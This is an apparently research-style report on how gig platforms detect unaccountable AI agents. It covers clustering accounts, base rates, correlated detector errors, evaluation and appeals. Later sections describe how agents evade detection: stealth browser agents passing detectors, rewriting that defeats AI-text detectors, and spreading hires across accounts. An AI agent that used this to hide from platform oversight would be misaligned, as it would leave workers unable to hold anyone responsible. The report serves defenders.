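Agents also make some of the signals that fraud teams use to link accounts less reliable. If an AI company runs its customers' browser agents in its own data centre, thousands of unrelated customers may share network addresses and have almost identical browsers, which can make their accounts look linked. Payment tokens can instead hide a real link, because one card may appear under different numbers on different accounts. The platform could still link those accounts if it receives the card's Payment Account Reference.

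### An example with five accounts

Imagine a site with 100,000 accounts, five of which share these traces:

| Shared trace | Accounts | Accounts on the site with this trace | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address of a mobile phone company | A, B, C | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| Wallet that supplied the money | C, D, E | 3 | 4.5 |
| Wording of the task description | D, E | 20 | 3.7 |

If every link counts equally, all five accounts end up in one group, because C shares an IP address with A and B and a wallet with D and E. But A and B are households that happen to use the same phone company, which routes many customers through one IP address.

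With a threshold of 4, the address link disappears. C remains connected to D and E through the wallet, and D and E have a total weight of 8.2. The group is now C, D and E, which is correct in this invented case because one man owns all three accounts and lets an agent post through them.

The wallet is useful evidence here because it is private and has funded nobody else. The same calculation could have been badly wrong for a large exchange, which might have funded only three accounts on this site but millions of wallets elsewhere. Counting only the accounts on this site would make a very common source look rare, so the team should count everyone the wallet has paid on the public ledger.

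In studying x402, Ling and colleagues did not treat a shared funder as proof of common control, because companies that manage wallets for agents often fund all their customers' wallets from one central account. On the ledger, this looks the same as one person funding many fake customers. They put more weight on money that returned to its source, since an honest company has no reason to send a seller's receipts back to the wallet that funded the buyers. A gig platform could similarly look for payments that go from a requester to a worker and then back to the requester.

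### Names and owners on RentAHuman and Moltbook

Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that software was rotating the three display names of RentAHuman's busiest MCP account to make its tasks harder to link. That is possible, but "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" also look like the result of someone setting up a connection and then naming a business. Changing the names would have misled only people who relied on them, because the account's identifier was public and stayed the same.

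Display names can also create false links. The "Cursor Agent" account had used the name "User" as well, so grouping tasks by display name would have split the busiest account into three and merged part of it with the "Cursor Agent" account.

A callback address can be better evidence than a name that accounts are linked. GroundAssist's Cloudflare tunnel address would strongly link any accounts that used it, because few others would use it. Its other address, 127.0.0.1, is useless for linking accounts because every computer has it.

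Moltbook had far better information about ownership. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database unprotected, and Li cites their finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 agents had ever posted as of 2 February. The owner records showed which agents belonged to the same person, which could only have been guessed from clustering, so a platform that lets people run several agents should record which account owns each one.

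Li also found four Moltbook accounts that had written 32% of the 405,707 comments in one analysis, nearly all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

The text of the comments fits a single operator less well. The four accounts' comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators or one operator with varied prompts. Four independent programs that all monitored new posts might also comment within seconds of each other. A better test would compare the 12-second gap with the gaps between equally busy accounts known to have different owners.

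### Why similar wallets may have different owners

Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, also produced clusters, but of a different kind. They studied Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency in seconds without an identity check. From 4.32 million wallets that had launched coins there, they selected the 50,895 with at least 15 launches. They measured four things about each wallet:

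- how many coins it launched per active day
- how often it left the coin's description empty
- how often its descriptions contained stock promotional phrases
- how varied its descriptions were

Long and Huang then applied K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every wallet to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its wallets, and repeats until the groups barely change. They set the number of groups to four and named the groups afterwards. The last two columns below are medians.

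| Group | Wallets | Coins per active day | Coins with promotional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Velocity Launchers | 9,725 | 29.0 | 0% |
| Passive Launchers | 15,985 | 4.2 | 0% |
| Template-Content Creators | 4,766 | 11.5 | 80% |
| Organic-Style Creators | 20,419 | 3.3 | 25% |

The wallets in each group behave alike but may have thousands of different owners, and one person could own wallets in all four groups. A group's name doesn't prove that its wallets are automated either. Long and Huang had no list of wallets known to belong to people or programs, and they warn that a human can write promotional phrases too. The "organic" group used more of these phrases than two of the other groups.

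The researchers got almost the same four groups when they repeated the analysis on random subsets of the wallets, so the sorting is reproducible. But K-means returns however many groups the user specifies, whatever the data, and by one standard measure two groups fitted better than four.

The study also found that 55% of the fastest wallets had less than 14 days of visible history. Their owners may have kept discarding wallets, but the histories may also look short because the researchers retrieved at most 100 transactions per wallet. At 29 launches a day, 100 transactions cover fewer than four active days. A platform could avoid this problem because it has complete account histories.

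### Agents that resemble their owners

If an agent picks up its owner's habits, two accounts run by the same person's agents might resemble each other even when they share no card or device. Luo and colleagues tested the first part of this idea. They matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared the two on 43 writing features covering topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This held even when owners had written no public profile for their agents, so the resemblance probably came partly from everyday use.

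This result is far from a method for linking accounts. An agent can be slightly more like its owner than like a stranger and still resemble thousands of other people, especially on a site where many owners discuss cryptocurrency and AI. The study compared agents with their owners but did not test whether its method could identify two agents with the same owner. It also had at most ten posts from X per person.

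Details that agents reveal about their owners might be more useful. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed sensitive personal information, such as a job, an illness or money trouble. If two requesters mention the same unusual job and the same sick dog, a reviewer has a reason to look for stronger links. Searching everyone's messages for such details would seriously invade their privacy, so a team should probably do it only after something else has raised suspicion.

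### Accounts that change in the same way

Accounts under common control may also change their behaviour together. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) turned each Twitter account's history into strings of symbols representing posts, reposts, replies, links, images and so on. It split the strings into sessions wherever the account had paused for more than an hour, then measured how much each session differed from the one before. The distribution of those differences became the account's profile, and a classifier labelled each account according to the most similar profiles.

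The new method had an average F1 of 0.88 across 32 influence campaigns. Three older, simpler methods, which looked for synchronised activity, shared hashtags and shared reposts, scored 0.76, 0.56 and 0.53 respectively. At least one of them beat the new method in eight of the campaigns. Two of the older methods also scored higher on a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, with 0.99 against the new method's 0.94. Those bots posted on similar schedules and shared similar content, which the simpler methods detect easily.

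The test favored the new method because the classifier had already seen every other account in the same campaign, correctly labeled, and half of all the accounts were positive cases. The method could therefore help a platform that has caught part of a group and wants to find the rest, but it offers much less to a team with no confirmed cases. It also needs at least three sessions per account, and many requesters will never produce that many.

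### North Korean workers behind borrowed accounts

The closest well-documented case of hidden operators on freelance sites is that of North Korean IT workers, who use false or borrowed identities to get remote jobs and send much of their pay to their government. They mostly take jobs rather than post them, but the platform faces a similar problem because a group it can't see controls several accounts, each registered with a plausible person's identity documents.

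In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI published guidance that included warning signs for freelance and payment platforms. Many of these were links between accounts:

- one network address used to log in to several accounts
- the same templates for bids and messages on different accounts
- several developers with similar paperwork who all received high ratings from one client within a short time
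- a client and a developer who used the same PayPal account

The PayPal link is the most relevant sign because it exposes fake requesters. The workers set up a client account, hired themselves and left a good review, but the money started and ended in the same place. Ling and colleagues looked for this loop on the blockchain. The guidance gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often each sign was right.

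Checks of identity documents and apparent location often failed to expose the workers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented out accounts. US prosecutors said in 2024 that he had managed as many as 871 proxy identities and supplied accounts on three freelance hiring platforms. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops in her Arizona home so that workers abroad could control them and appear to be in the United States. Her scheme involved more than 300 US companies and about $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

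Chapman's arrangement hid each worker from his employer but gave dozens of them the same address. A company that employed only one of them could hardly have noticed the overlap. A platform hosting many of their accounts would have had a better chance, provided it didn't dismiss the shared address as an ordinary household or office.

### Agencies, resellers and one agent with many accounts

Payment records, text and posting times may not be enough to tell whether one agent is running a group of accounts. If 30 accounts share a funding source and post similar tasks, one agent may be running them all. But they may also belong to a marketing agency that opened an account for each client and pays every bill with the company card, or to 30 strangers who bought prepaid credit from the same reseller.

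Agencies, resellers and single agents using many accounts are easier to tell apart by what happens after posting. An agency should be able to name the client behind each task and produce a contract. A reseller's customers will probably log in from different devices, reply in different styles and want unrelated work done. If one agent is using all the accounts, the workers' results may go to the same place, or a worker turned down by one account may get a message from another that refers to the earlier conversation. None of this is conclusive, because agencies also reuse staff, software and storage.

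The distinction also affects whom the platform holds responsible for the tasks. If an agency or a single agent runs all 30 accounts and one of them belongs to a verified company, the platform could use that company to identify who is behind the other 29. If the accounts are linked only through a reseller, the platform would attribute them to the wrong company and could suspend 29 unrelated customers for something one customer did.

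## Combining the signals and acting on a flag

A single posting can come with half a dozen pieces of evidence. The account may post in bursts, the browser session may look automated, and the payment may lead back to a verified card. A team has to combine this evidence into one decision, and the rarity of agent postings matters as much as the quality of the tests. Security researchers have long known this. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits a system for detecting computer break-ins.

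### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds that a posting comes from an unaccountable agent are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on those odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

When the test flags a posting, the likelihood ratio is the recall divided by the false positive rate. When it doesn't, the ratio is (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate). If a second test is independent of the first, the team also multiplies by the second test's ratio.

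Suppose a hypothetical site receives a million postings a month, 20 of them from unaccountable agents. The odds that any one posting comes from such an agent are about 1 to 50,000. A test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90, so a flag raises those odds to about 1 to 556. The table shows the same calculation as counts of postings. It then repeats the calculation for all undeclared agents, which are an easier target, at an assumed base rate of 5%.

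| | Unaccountable agents (20 postings) | All undeclared agents (50,000 postings) |
|---|---|---|
| One test: correct flags | 18 | 45,000 |
| One test: wrong flags | About 10,000 | 9,500 |
| One test: precision | 0.2% | 83% |
| Two independent tests: correct flags | 16 | 40,500 |
| Two independent tests: wrong flags | 100 | 95 |
| Two independent tests: precision | 14% | 99.8% |

The same test is nearly useless for one question and quite good for the other. The team would have to investigate about 120,000 flags a year to find 18 postings a month. For comparison, Upwork received 240,800 user reports in 2025 (Upwork, 2026), on a site with over two million job posts a year.

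The table assumes that the team acts only when both tests flag a posting. If it acted when either test flagged one, recall would rise to 99%, but the tests would wrongly flag almost 20,000 postings and precision would fall to 0.1%. Adding detectors can therefore make a system worse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's flags would be correct, compared with 57% for the component alone.

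Precision measured elsewhere is also a poor guide. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets made up mostly of target items. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% of items were targets, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule. A vendor that advertises "95% precision" should be able to give the base rate in its test data.

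### Most wrong flags may be real agents

A 1% false positive rate is optimistic for a test meant to detect unaccountable agents. Platforms can't use mouse movements or prose style to distinguish an abandoned agent from one whose owner is watching, so a test based on those signals will flag both.

If both invented targets are on the same site, the 20 postings by unaccountable agents are among the 50,000 by undeclared agents. The test flags 18 of the 20, along with about 45,000 postings by accountable agents, meaning those that have a principal, and 9,500 by people. Its precision for unaccountable agents is therefore 0.03%. A second test of the same kind clears nearly all the postings by people but leaves about 40,500 by accountable agents, so precision rises only to 0.04%, and a third or fourth test would hardly help.

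The team needs evidence about whether anyone is responsible for the agent, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) argues that when evidence about who wrote a student essay is weak, the solution is sometimes a better test rather than a more confident classifier. The finished essay contains a fixed amount of evidence, but an examiner can get more by questioning the student and choosing each question based on the last answer.

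On a gig platform, the better experiment could be a message asking the account holder to confirm the task and name the person responsible. If 98% of accountable requesters replied within a few days and no unaccountable agent could reply, about 1,100 of the 54,500 flagged postings would remain, including all 18 from unaccountable agents. Precision would still be only 1.6%, but people can investigate 1,100 postings. An agent that reads its owner's email might also confirm, and the team would miss it.

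### When two signals are really one

The 14% in the table depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. If each has a false positive rate a, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of other postings that both wrongly flag is:

a² + ρa(1 − a)

If two signals each wrongly flag 1% of human postings and their errors are uncorrelated, both will wrongly flag the same posting 0.01% of the time, or 100 times in a million. With a correlation of just 0.1, that rises to 0.109%, or 1,090 in a million, and precision drops from 14% to 1.5%.

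Many of the signals on a gig platform probably overlap because they all respond to automation. A cleaning firm's script may use an API key, post on a schedule, reuse a template and send instant stock replies. A score that treats these signals as independent would count four pieces of evidence for an AI agent, when all four show only that the firm uses a script.

Different AI-text detectors can make many of the same mistakes. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would be expected to flag the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, which several early detectors treated as a sign of AI writing.

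Moltbook seems to be the opposite case. Li found almost no association between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or the characteristics of its owner's Twitter account. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li interprets this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. For example, an owner might tell an agent to post adverts on its regular schedule, and the content would then reveal the owner's involvement, which timing would miss.

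But two good tests for the same thing should agree. If half the accounts were human-prompted, two tests with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would have a correlation of about 0.8, because both would flag mostly the same accounts. Two tests that each flagged 60% of the human-prompted accounts and 40% of the rest would have a correlation of 0.04, but such tests are barely better than guessing. Li's result is therefore about what we would expect if both signals were very weak or one carried no information. The signals may still complement each other as measures of different things, but a team shouldn't multiply them together as if both were evidence that an account is human-prompted.

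Li's paper also contains evidence that timing and content are associated. When Li grouped posts by meaning, those from accounts with irregular timing were concentrated in promotional and spam clusters, which Li calls independent validation of the timing labels. A few prolific spammers could explain why the two results differ, since this analysis counted posts and the other compared accounts. But Li can't really treat a lack of association as a sign of separate dimensions and also treat an association as validation.

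A platform can check whether its two tests wrongly flag the same postings even if it has never confirmed an unaccountable agent. It can run both tests on, say, 100,000 postings whose principals it has already verified. If each test wrongly flags 1% of them and the errors are independent, about ten postings will be flagged by both. If both tests flag 109 of the same postings, the correlation between their errors is 0.1.

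### Where true labels come from

To measure recall and false positives, a team needs postings whose origin it already knows. Verified companies and households can supply accountable postings. Declared agents are an easy source of agent postings, but they may behave differently from undeclared agents.

Human readers can label what a task asks for much more accurately than keyword rules can, though they can't label who posted it. The extractor in YeckehZaare's May audit caught only 10.4% of the requests for identity proof and 13.9% of the requests for repeated checks. For location proof it matched too many tasks, and human review rejected 120 of its 169 matches. A classifier trained on those matches would have learned the extractor's errors.

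User reports provide a rough check on recall. In 2024, Upwork's automated systems had already detected 87% of the user-reported job posts that the company acted on. Users can report only the posts they notice, which aren't a random sample of bad posts, so this figure may not be a fair estimate of recall. In 2025, a new check using language models caught nearly 40,000 violating jobs that its other models and users had both missed.

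A random audit of unflagged postings avoids this bias, but it is slow. At the hypothetical 5% base rate, investigators who examined 1,000 unflagged postings would find about five missed agents. If they were looking only for unaccountable agents, they would be searching for two postings in 990,000.

The remaining option is for the platform to run agents itself. Staff can set up test accounts, give different agents a budget and a goal, and see which of their postings the detector flags. Wang and colleagues gave each agent and each student a separate version of their test website at a random address, so they knew who had made each visit. A gig platform could similarly keep a list of which postings came from its test agents and hide it from the people who review flags. It should also pay any workers who take the test tasks, or close the tasks before anyone applies. This test will measure recall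 only for the agents that staff thought to try.

### Testing on unfamiliar agents

A detector may do well on familiar agents because it has learned their quirks. Wang and colleagues' classifier achieved near-perfect scores, but the same seven agents appeared in its training and test data. A harder test would remove every session by one agent, such as Skyvern, from the training data, check whether the classifier still recognised Skyvern as an agent, and repeat this for the other six. The team should also test the classifier on people whose sessions were not in the training data, since it can learn one person's habits, such as fast typing.

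*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how much can go wrong without such tests. It covers a different problem, detecting agents that an attacker has taken over through instructions planted in an email or web page. The detectors look for signs of this in the agent's record of tool use. In 11 earlier evaluations, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test data, far more than a security team would normally see.

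One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct. That share was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were chosen to resemble attacks. On a gig platform, agencies and scheduled scripts can resemble AI agents, so a test set made up of households would make any detector look more accurate than it is.

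The detectors did even worse on a second collection of agent records, where none of those trained on the first collection did better than chance. One kind scored 0.996 when it was trained on the second collection instead. A general language model that was given instructions but not trained on either collection scored 0.930. That may encourage a team that wants to use a language model as a reviewer, but at a 2% attack rate, fewer than 10% of the model's flags would have been correct.

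### Counting requesters and reporting uncertainty

A detector can look good just because it recognises one busy account. A rule that recognised only RentAHuman's busiest MCP account would have found 43% of February's MCP tasks but only one of the ten requesters. Similarly, testing a detector on a thousand runs of the same agent gives little evidence of how well it detects other agents. A team should therefore report recall by requester and by agent system as well as by posting.

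An error rate based on a small count is uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar report that their seven rules wrongly flagged one of about 250 benign postings, or 0.4%. Even if that count is right, the true rate could be about 2%, which on the invented site would mean 20,000 wrong flags a month instead of 4,000. Their count of false positives also excludes obvious tests and spam, which a working system would have to deal with.

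If a test flags none of n benign postings, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that a pair of tests has the combined rate of 0.01% in the table, a team would need to run the pair on about 30,000 benign postings from unrelated requesters and get no false positives. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but they calculate that its precision at a 2% attack rate could be as low as 77%.

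### Matching the response to the likely error

A flag that is right 2% of the time is worthless as grounds for a ban but may be a good reason to send a message. If B is the benefit of a response when the flag is right and C is the harm when it is wrong, the response is worthwhile when precision exceeds:

C / (B + C)

If a wrong suspension does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the team needs 95% precision. If catching a target is worth 99 times the nuisance of a confirmation message, 1% precision is enough. Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but to use the formula the team at least has to state its estimates.

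| Response | What it costs an honest requester | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the posting's records for longer | Some privacy | Very low |
| Ask the requester to confirm the task | A minute or two | Low |
| Tell applicants what the platform hasn't verified | Perhaps some applicants | Low, if the notice is factual |
| Limit the rate of posting | Almost nothing for a household, a lot for an agency | Moderate |
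| Check identity again | Paperwork and delay | Moderate |
| Hold escrow | A stalled job | High |
| Suspend the account | Lost work, money and reputation | Very high, with human review |

Applicants need a notice that is true even when the detector is wrong. "The requester has not confirmed this task" meets that standard, while "This requester may be an AI" could drive workers away from an honest person. Limiting how often an account can post helps against bursts of tasks, but not against an agent that posts only once.

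Holding funds in escrow can hurt the worker more than the requester, so the platform should ideally complete its checks before work starts. If suspicion arises later, it could stop refunds to the requester while still paying for finished work. Suspending the account may end the only activity that a team wanting early warning can observe, so the team should save the messages, payment records and access logs first.

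Teams can also choose which postings to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate, and that a phone call before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. If ten of the invented site's 20 target postings were among 20,000 tasks asking for accounts or identity checks, the base rate in that group would be one in 2,000 instead of one in 50,000. One test would then flag nine of the ten along with about 200 others, a precision of 4%. It would miss the other ten target postings because they asked for something ordinary and so fell outside the group being checked.

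### What Upwork and Reddit do

Upwork publishes an unusual amount about how it acts on flags. Its automated models for judging job posts must sustain at least 90% accuracy before they can trigger a mild action, such as an educational message or an easily resolved restriction, and at least 95% before they can trigger a permanent block. In 2025, Upwork automatically enforced 37.2% of the takedowns its models surfaced, and humans reviewed the rest. The company also requires high-risk clients to pass extra verification before they interact with freelancers, and in 2025 it added automated detection of unauthorised bots.

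"Accuracy" is an awkward measure if it means the share of all posts that the model classifies correctly, because a model that never flagged anything would score 95% when only 5% of posts broke the rules. If Upwork means precision, the 95% standard is demanding and sensible. According to the company's report for 2024, staff continuously sample fully automated decisions and track both precision and false positive rates, so Upwork may well mean something stricter than plain accuracy.

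Reddit has a similar ladder for bots. According to PPC Land, under a policy announced on 25 March 2026, Reddit labels permitted automated accounts, removes spam, asks some suspicious accounts to verify that a human is present, and gives users better tools for reporting bots. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that "fishy" accounts must use a method such as Face ID or a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device), and Reddit may restrict those that fail.

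This would suit a gig platform that only wanted to know whether a person was there. But Reddit deliberately keeps the check separate from the user's identity, and a worker who hasn't been paid needs the name of whoever posted the task.

### Wrong flags and appeals

Wrong flags won't fall evenly on honest requesters. Suppose 3% of them dictate their text or navigate by keyboard because of a disability, and a browser test flags 20% of this group but only 0.4% of other honest requesters. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but the 3% receive about 60% of the wrong flags. A team that looked only at the overall rate would miss this. Some disabled people may also rely on a browser agent to fill in forms, so a platform could be wrong to penalise a requester even when it has correctly detected an agent.

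People who write in a foreign language face a similar risk from text detectors. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the false positive rate of 2023 detectors fell from 61.3% to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, so using AI made the writers look more human. Schnell also cites a later study of essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, in which purpose-built detectors were nearly perfect and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. A platform would have to measure false positives on its own job posts in each language.

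Even experienced teams reverse many of the decisions that users appeal. In 2024, Upwork approved 4,054 of 9,894 appeals against permanent suspensions, or 41%. It also approved 10,790 of 12,634 appeals against temporary suspensions, but about 96% of those approvals were granted because the user had completed a required step. The median appeal took 6.4 hours. In the EU, where users have a legal right to challenge such decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed internally, according to the European Commission. These percentages probably overstate the error rate for all decisions, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. EU law also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the Commission.

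An appeal against an AI-agent flag should go to a person who can look at new evidence, since running the same text through the same detector again would achieve nothing. The platform should tell the requester what it needs to know, usually who is responsible for the task and whether they approved it. It should also accept more than one kind of proof. For example, someone who can't use a face scan could take a phone call or supply a company registration. Asking requesters to prove that they are human would be insulting and irrelevant, since an honest requester may well have used an agent.

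Heavily automated businesses need a way to avoid appealing every week. After a business passes one check, the platform could record the responsible person, approve the business's usual volume and kinds of task, and stop flagging tasks within those limits until the approval expires a few months later.

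## How well the signals hold against agents that adapt

Researchers have tested most of the detectors described so far on agents that made little effort to hide. A platform that questions or suspends flagged requesters gives agents and their owners a reason to avoid being flagged. Some agents also come with features meant to avoid bot detection, whether or not their owners have thought about it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, studied six web agents and found such features in all the open-source ones.

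### What it costs to change each signal

The signals differ greatly in how much it costs to change them. This table runs roughly from the cheapest to the dearest.

| Signal | Cost of changing it | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the task | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Posting and reply times | Almost nothing | Speed |
| Access channel | Little | The convenience of an API, and it now leaves a browser session |
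| Browser session | Skilled work, unless someone shares the result | Some speed and reliability |
| What the task asks for | Depends on the goal | Perhaps the thing it wanted |
| Checked identity | Another person's help, or a stolen or forged identity | Secrecy, if that person talks |
| Source of money | An account or wallet that leads to someone else | Control over the money, and secrecy |

Measurements exist only for wording and browser sessions, so the rest of this ranking of the signals is based on reasoning. There seem to be no published figures for the cost of getting past a gig platform's identity or payment checks.

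The best evidence of what accounts and identity checks cost comes from abusive postings on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar found requesters offering $3–5 for a registration that included an identity check, mostly on cryptocurrency exchanges, $12–15 for new email accounts, and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Workers filled very few of the places, so the going rate may be higher. But the offers suggest that a checked identity costs little, though more than rewording a task. The price may matter less than the risk that the person who supplies the identity will report the arrangement.

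Kang and colleagues, who built the MARK classifier, also argue that a person's request timing and headers would be moderately hard to fake, their mouse and keyboard behaviour harder, and their browser's encryption handshake hardest. The claim about the handshake is doubtful for a gig platform, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser doesn't need to fake its handshake. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a user's own machine often had the same handshake as a person's browser on that machine.

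### AI-text detectors

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine AI-text detectors on altered versions of human and AI texts. With each detector set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars caught 74% of the unaltered AI texts. Paraphrasing by software reduced this to 68%, and a lighter alteration that preserved the meaning better reduced it to 30%.

Some alterations change only the characters, in ways a reader wouldn't notice. These hurt detection even more, but cleaning up the text before testing it undid most of the damage. Cleaning also protects honest people. One detector flagged 98% of human texts as AI-written after the researchers altered the characters, and 1% once the texts were cleaned. A platform that uses an AI-text detector should therefore clean every posting first.

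A detector can also lose accuracy without anyone trying to fool it. For eight of the nine detectors, which model wrote the text mattered more than any of the alterations. Those models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply today, but a platform should expect to retest its detector whenever a popular new model comes out. *ARB* (2026), a paper on rewritten text, cites a similar result by Mady and colleagues, in which trained detectors that were nearly perfect on ChatGPT's answers lost 12–13 percentage points of accuracy on translated, summarised or paraphrased versions.

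Detectors do much worse against deliberate adaptation. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, adapted AI texts to avoid detection, and the average recall of four detectors fell to 2.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Recall also fell for detectors they had not adapted the texts against. Neither they nor Shill and Nandi tested Pangram or GPTZero, the commercial detectors that did so well on undisguised text, and those may hold up better. Even so, they would be of little use to a gig platform, because so many honest requesters use AI to write their tasks.

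### Web-agent detectors

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate people from simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 browser sessions by an AI agent. Three of the classifiers each misclassified 30% to 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth caught all of them.

The researchers then added "agent" as a third category, and the new classifiers recognised every agent session, including all 1,274 that were disguised. There were four levels of disguise, the last of which replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

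However, every agent session used Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser with software, and the classifiers were recognising its traces. Choudhary and colleagues write that agents controlling the computer in some other way would likely escape detection. All the agent sessions also came from one AI model, while the human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs. The classifiers may therefore have learned some differences between the two sets of recordings rather than between agents and people, although removing the measurements most closely tied to the task didn't affect the result.

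The paper also shows that a high detection rate can mislead anyone buying a detector. A classifier that used only one measurement caught 100% of agents because it flagged everybody.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an agent designed to avoid detection. Two published detectors for web forms flagged all 139 sessions by ordinary agents but none of the ten by this agent. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier, which had recognised all seven agents in its own tests, classified this one as human in all 30 sessions. Because the form detectors were tested on only ten of the agent's sessions, their true detection rate for it could be as high as about a quarter. The agent's timing between actions still differed from people's, and defenders could try to use that difference to detect it.

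These results make sense if most current detectors recognise the software that controls the browser. They catch an agent that disguises its movements but keeps that software, and may miss one that uses purpose-built software. Building such software takes skill, but using a copy might not, so disguising a session could quickly become easier once somebody shares a working tool.

A detector can also fail on devices that weren't in its training data. Nilforushan and colleagues trained a classifier on the browser details that Wang and colleagues collected. When tested on data left out of training, it had an AUROC of 0.980 for new browsers but only 0.618 for new devices (0.5 is chance). The seven agents in the data used only seven devices between them, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise the devices.

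Fayolle and colleagues' results are more encouraging for platforms. They set up test websites behind various defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Two of the six agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through every defence, though Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tried. But when the researchers combined network addresses, handshakes and browser details, a classifier identified whether a visitor was human or which tool was behind the visit with 99.3% accuracy. Stealth modes often made agents easier to spot because the details they changed were inconsistent with each other. One agent failed two checks in stealth mode that it passed in its normal mode.

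The 99.3% figure has the usual weakness, because the same tools appeared in the training and test data and the human visits came from the researchers' own two machines. Several of the tools also changed noticeably during the four-month study.

### Detectors of coordinated accounts

Social bot detectors that work well on one operator's accounts can do much worse on another's. In the Twitter study by Ariyarathne and colleagues, two simple methods were almost perfect on the ChatGPT bots but did much worse on the 32 influence campaigns. The one based on shared reposts scored zero in nine campaigns and averaged 0.53. Half the accounts were coordinated, so flagging every account would have scored about 0.67. The score of the study's own method fell much less.

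None of these accounts was responding to the detectors in the study, so the drop comes from operators using different tactics. Operators who knew what the detector looked for might cause a larger drop. The data is also old and comes from Twitter, where accounts post far more often than a typical requester on a gig platform.

### Detectors without such a test

Several of the methods that a gig platform might copy have never been tested against an agent that was trying to evade them. Kang and colleagues reasoned about how MARK would handle disguised agents but left the experiments to future work. They also didn't test MARK on later versions of the same agents, and they accept that it could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

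Mehta and Deshkumar didn't test their seven rules on requesters who adapt, and they attribute the low error rate to how crude the abuse was. No one has tested the posting-time methods from Moltbook and RentAHuman against adapting agents either, although timing is among the easiest things for an agent to change.

### Three hundred hires a month

An agent that changes one signal may strengthen another. Suppose an agent wants to hire 300 people a month on a site where a busy but ordinary requester posts ten tasks a month. It would stand out immediately if it used one account. Keeping each account to ten tasks would require 30 accounts, and each additional account gives the platform another chance to notice that two of them share a card, device or phone number.

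With H hires a month and r hires per account, the agent needs k = H/r accounts, which form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a probability q of sharing a trace that the platform can see, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one visible link is:

1 − (1 − q)^(k(k − 1)/2)

The table uses an invented q of 1%.

| Hires per account each month | Accounts | Pairs | Chance of at least one link |
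|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 30 | 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 435 | 99% |
| 5 | 60 | 1,770 | Nearly 100% |

If an agent halves the pace at which each account posts, it needs twice as many accounts to post the same number of tasks, which creates roughly four times as many pairs of accounts that clustering could link. An agent that slows its accounts too much in order to look like a household therefore becomes easier to find through clustering.

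If a more careful agent cuts the chance of a link between any two accounts to 0.1%, the chance of any link among 30 accounts drops to 35%. The pairs won't really be independent, though. If one wallet pays for all 30 accounts, the platform can link them all at once. An agent that keeps everything separate may leave no links at all.

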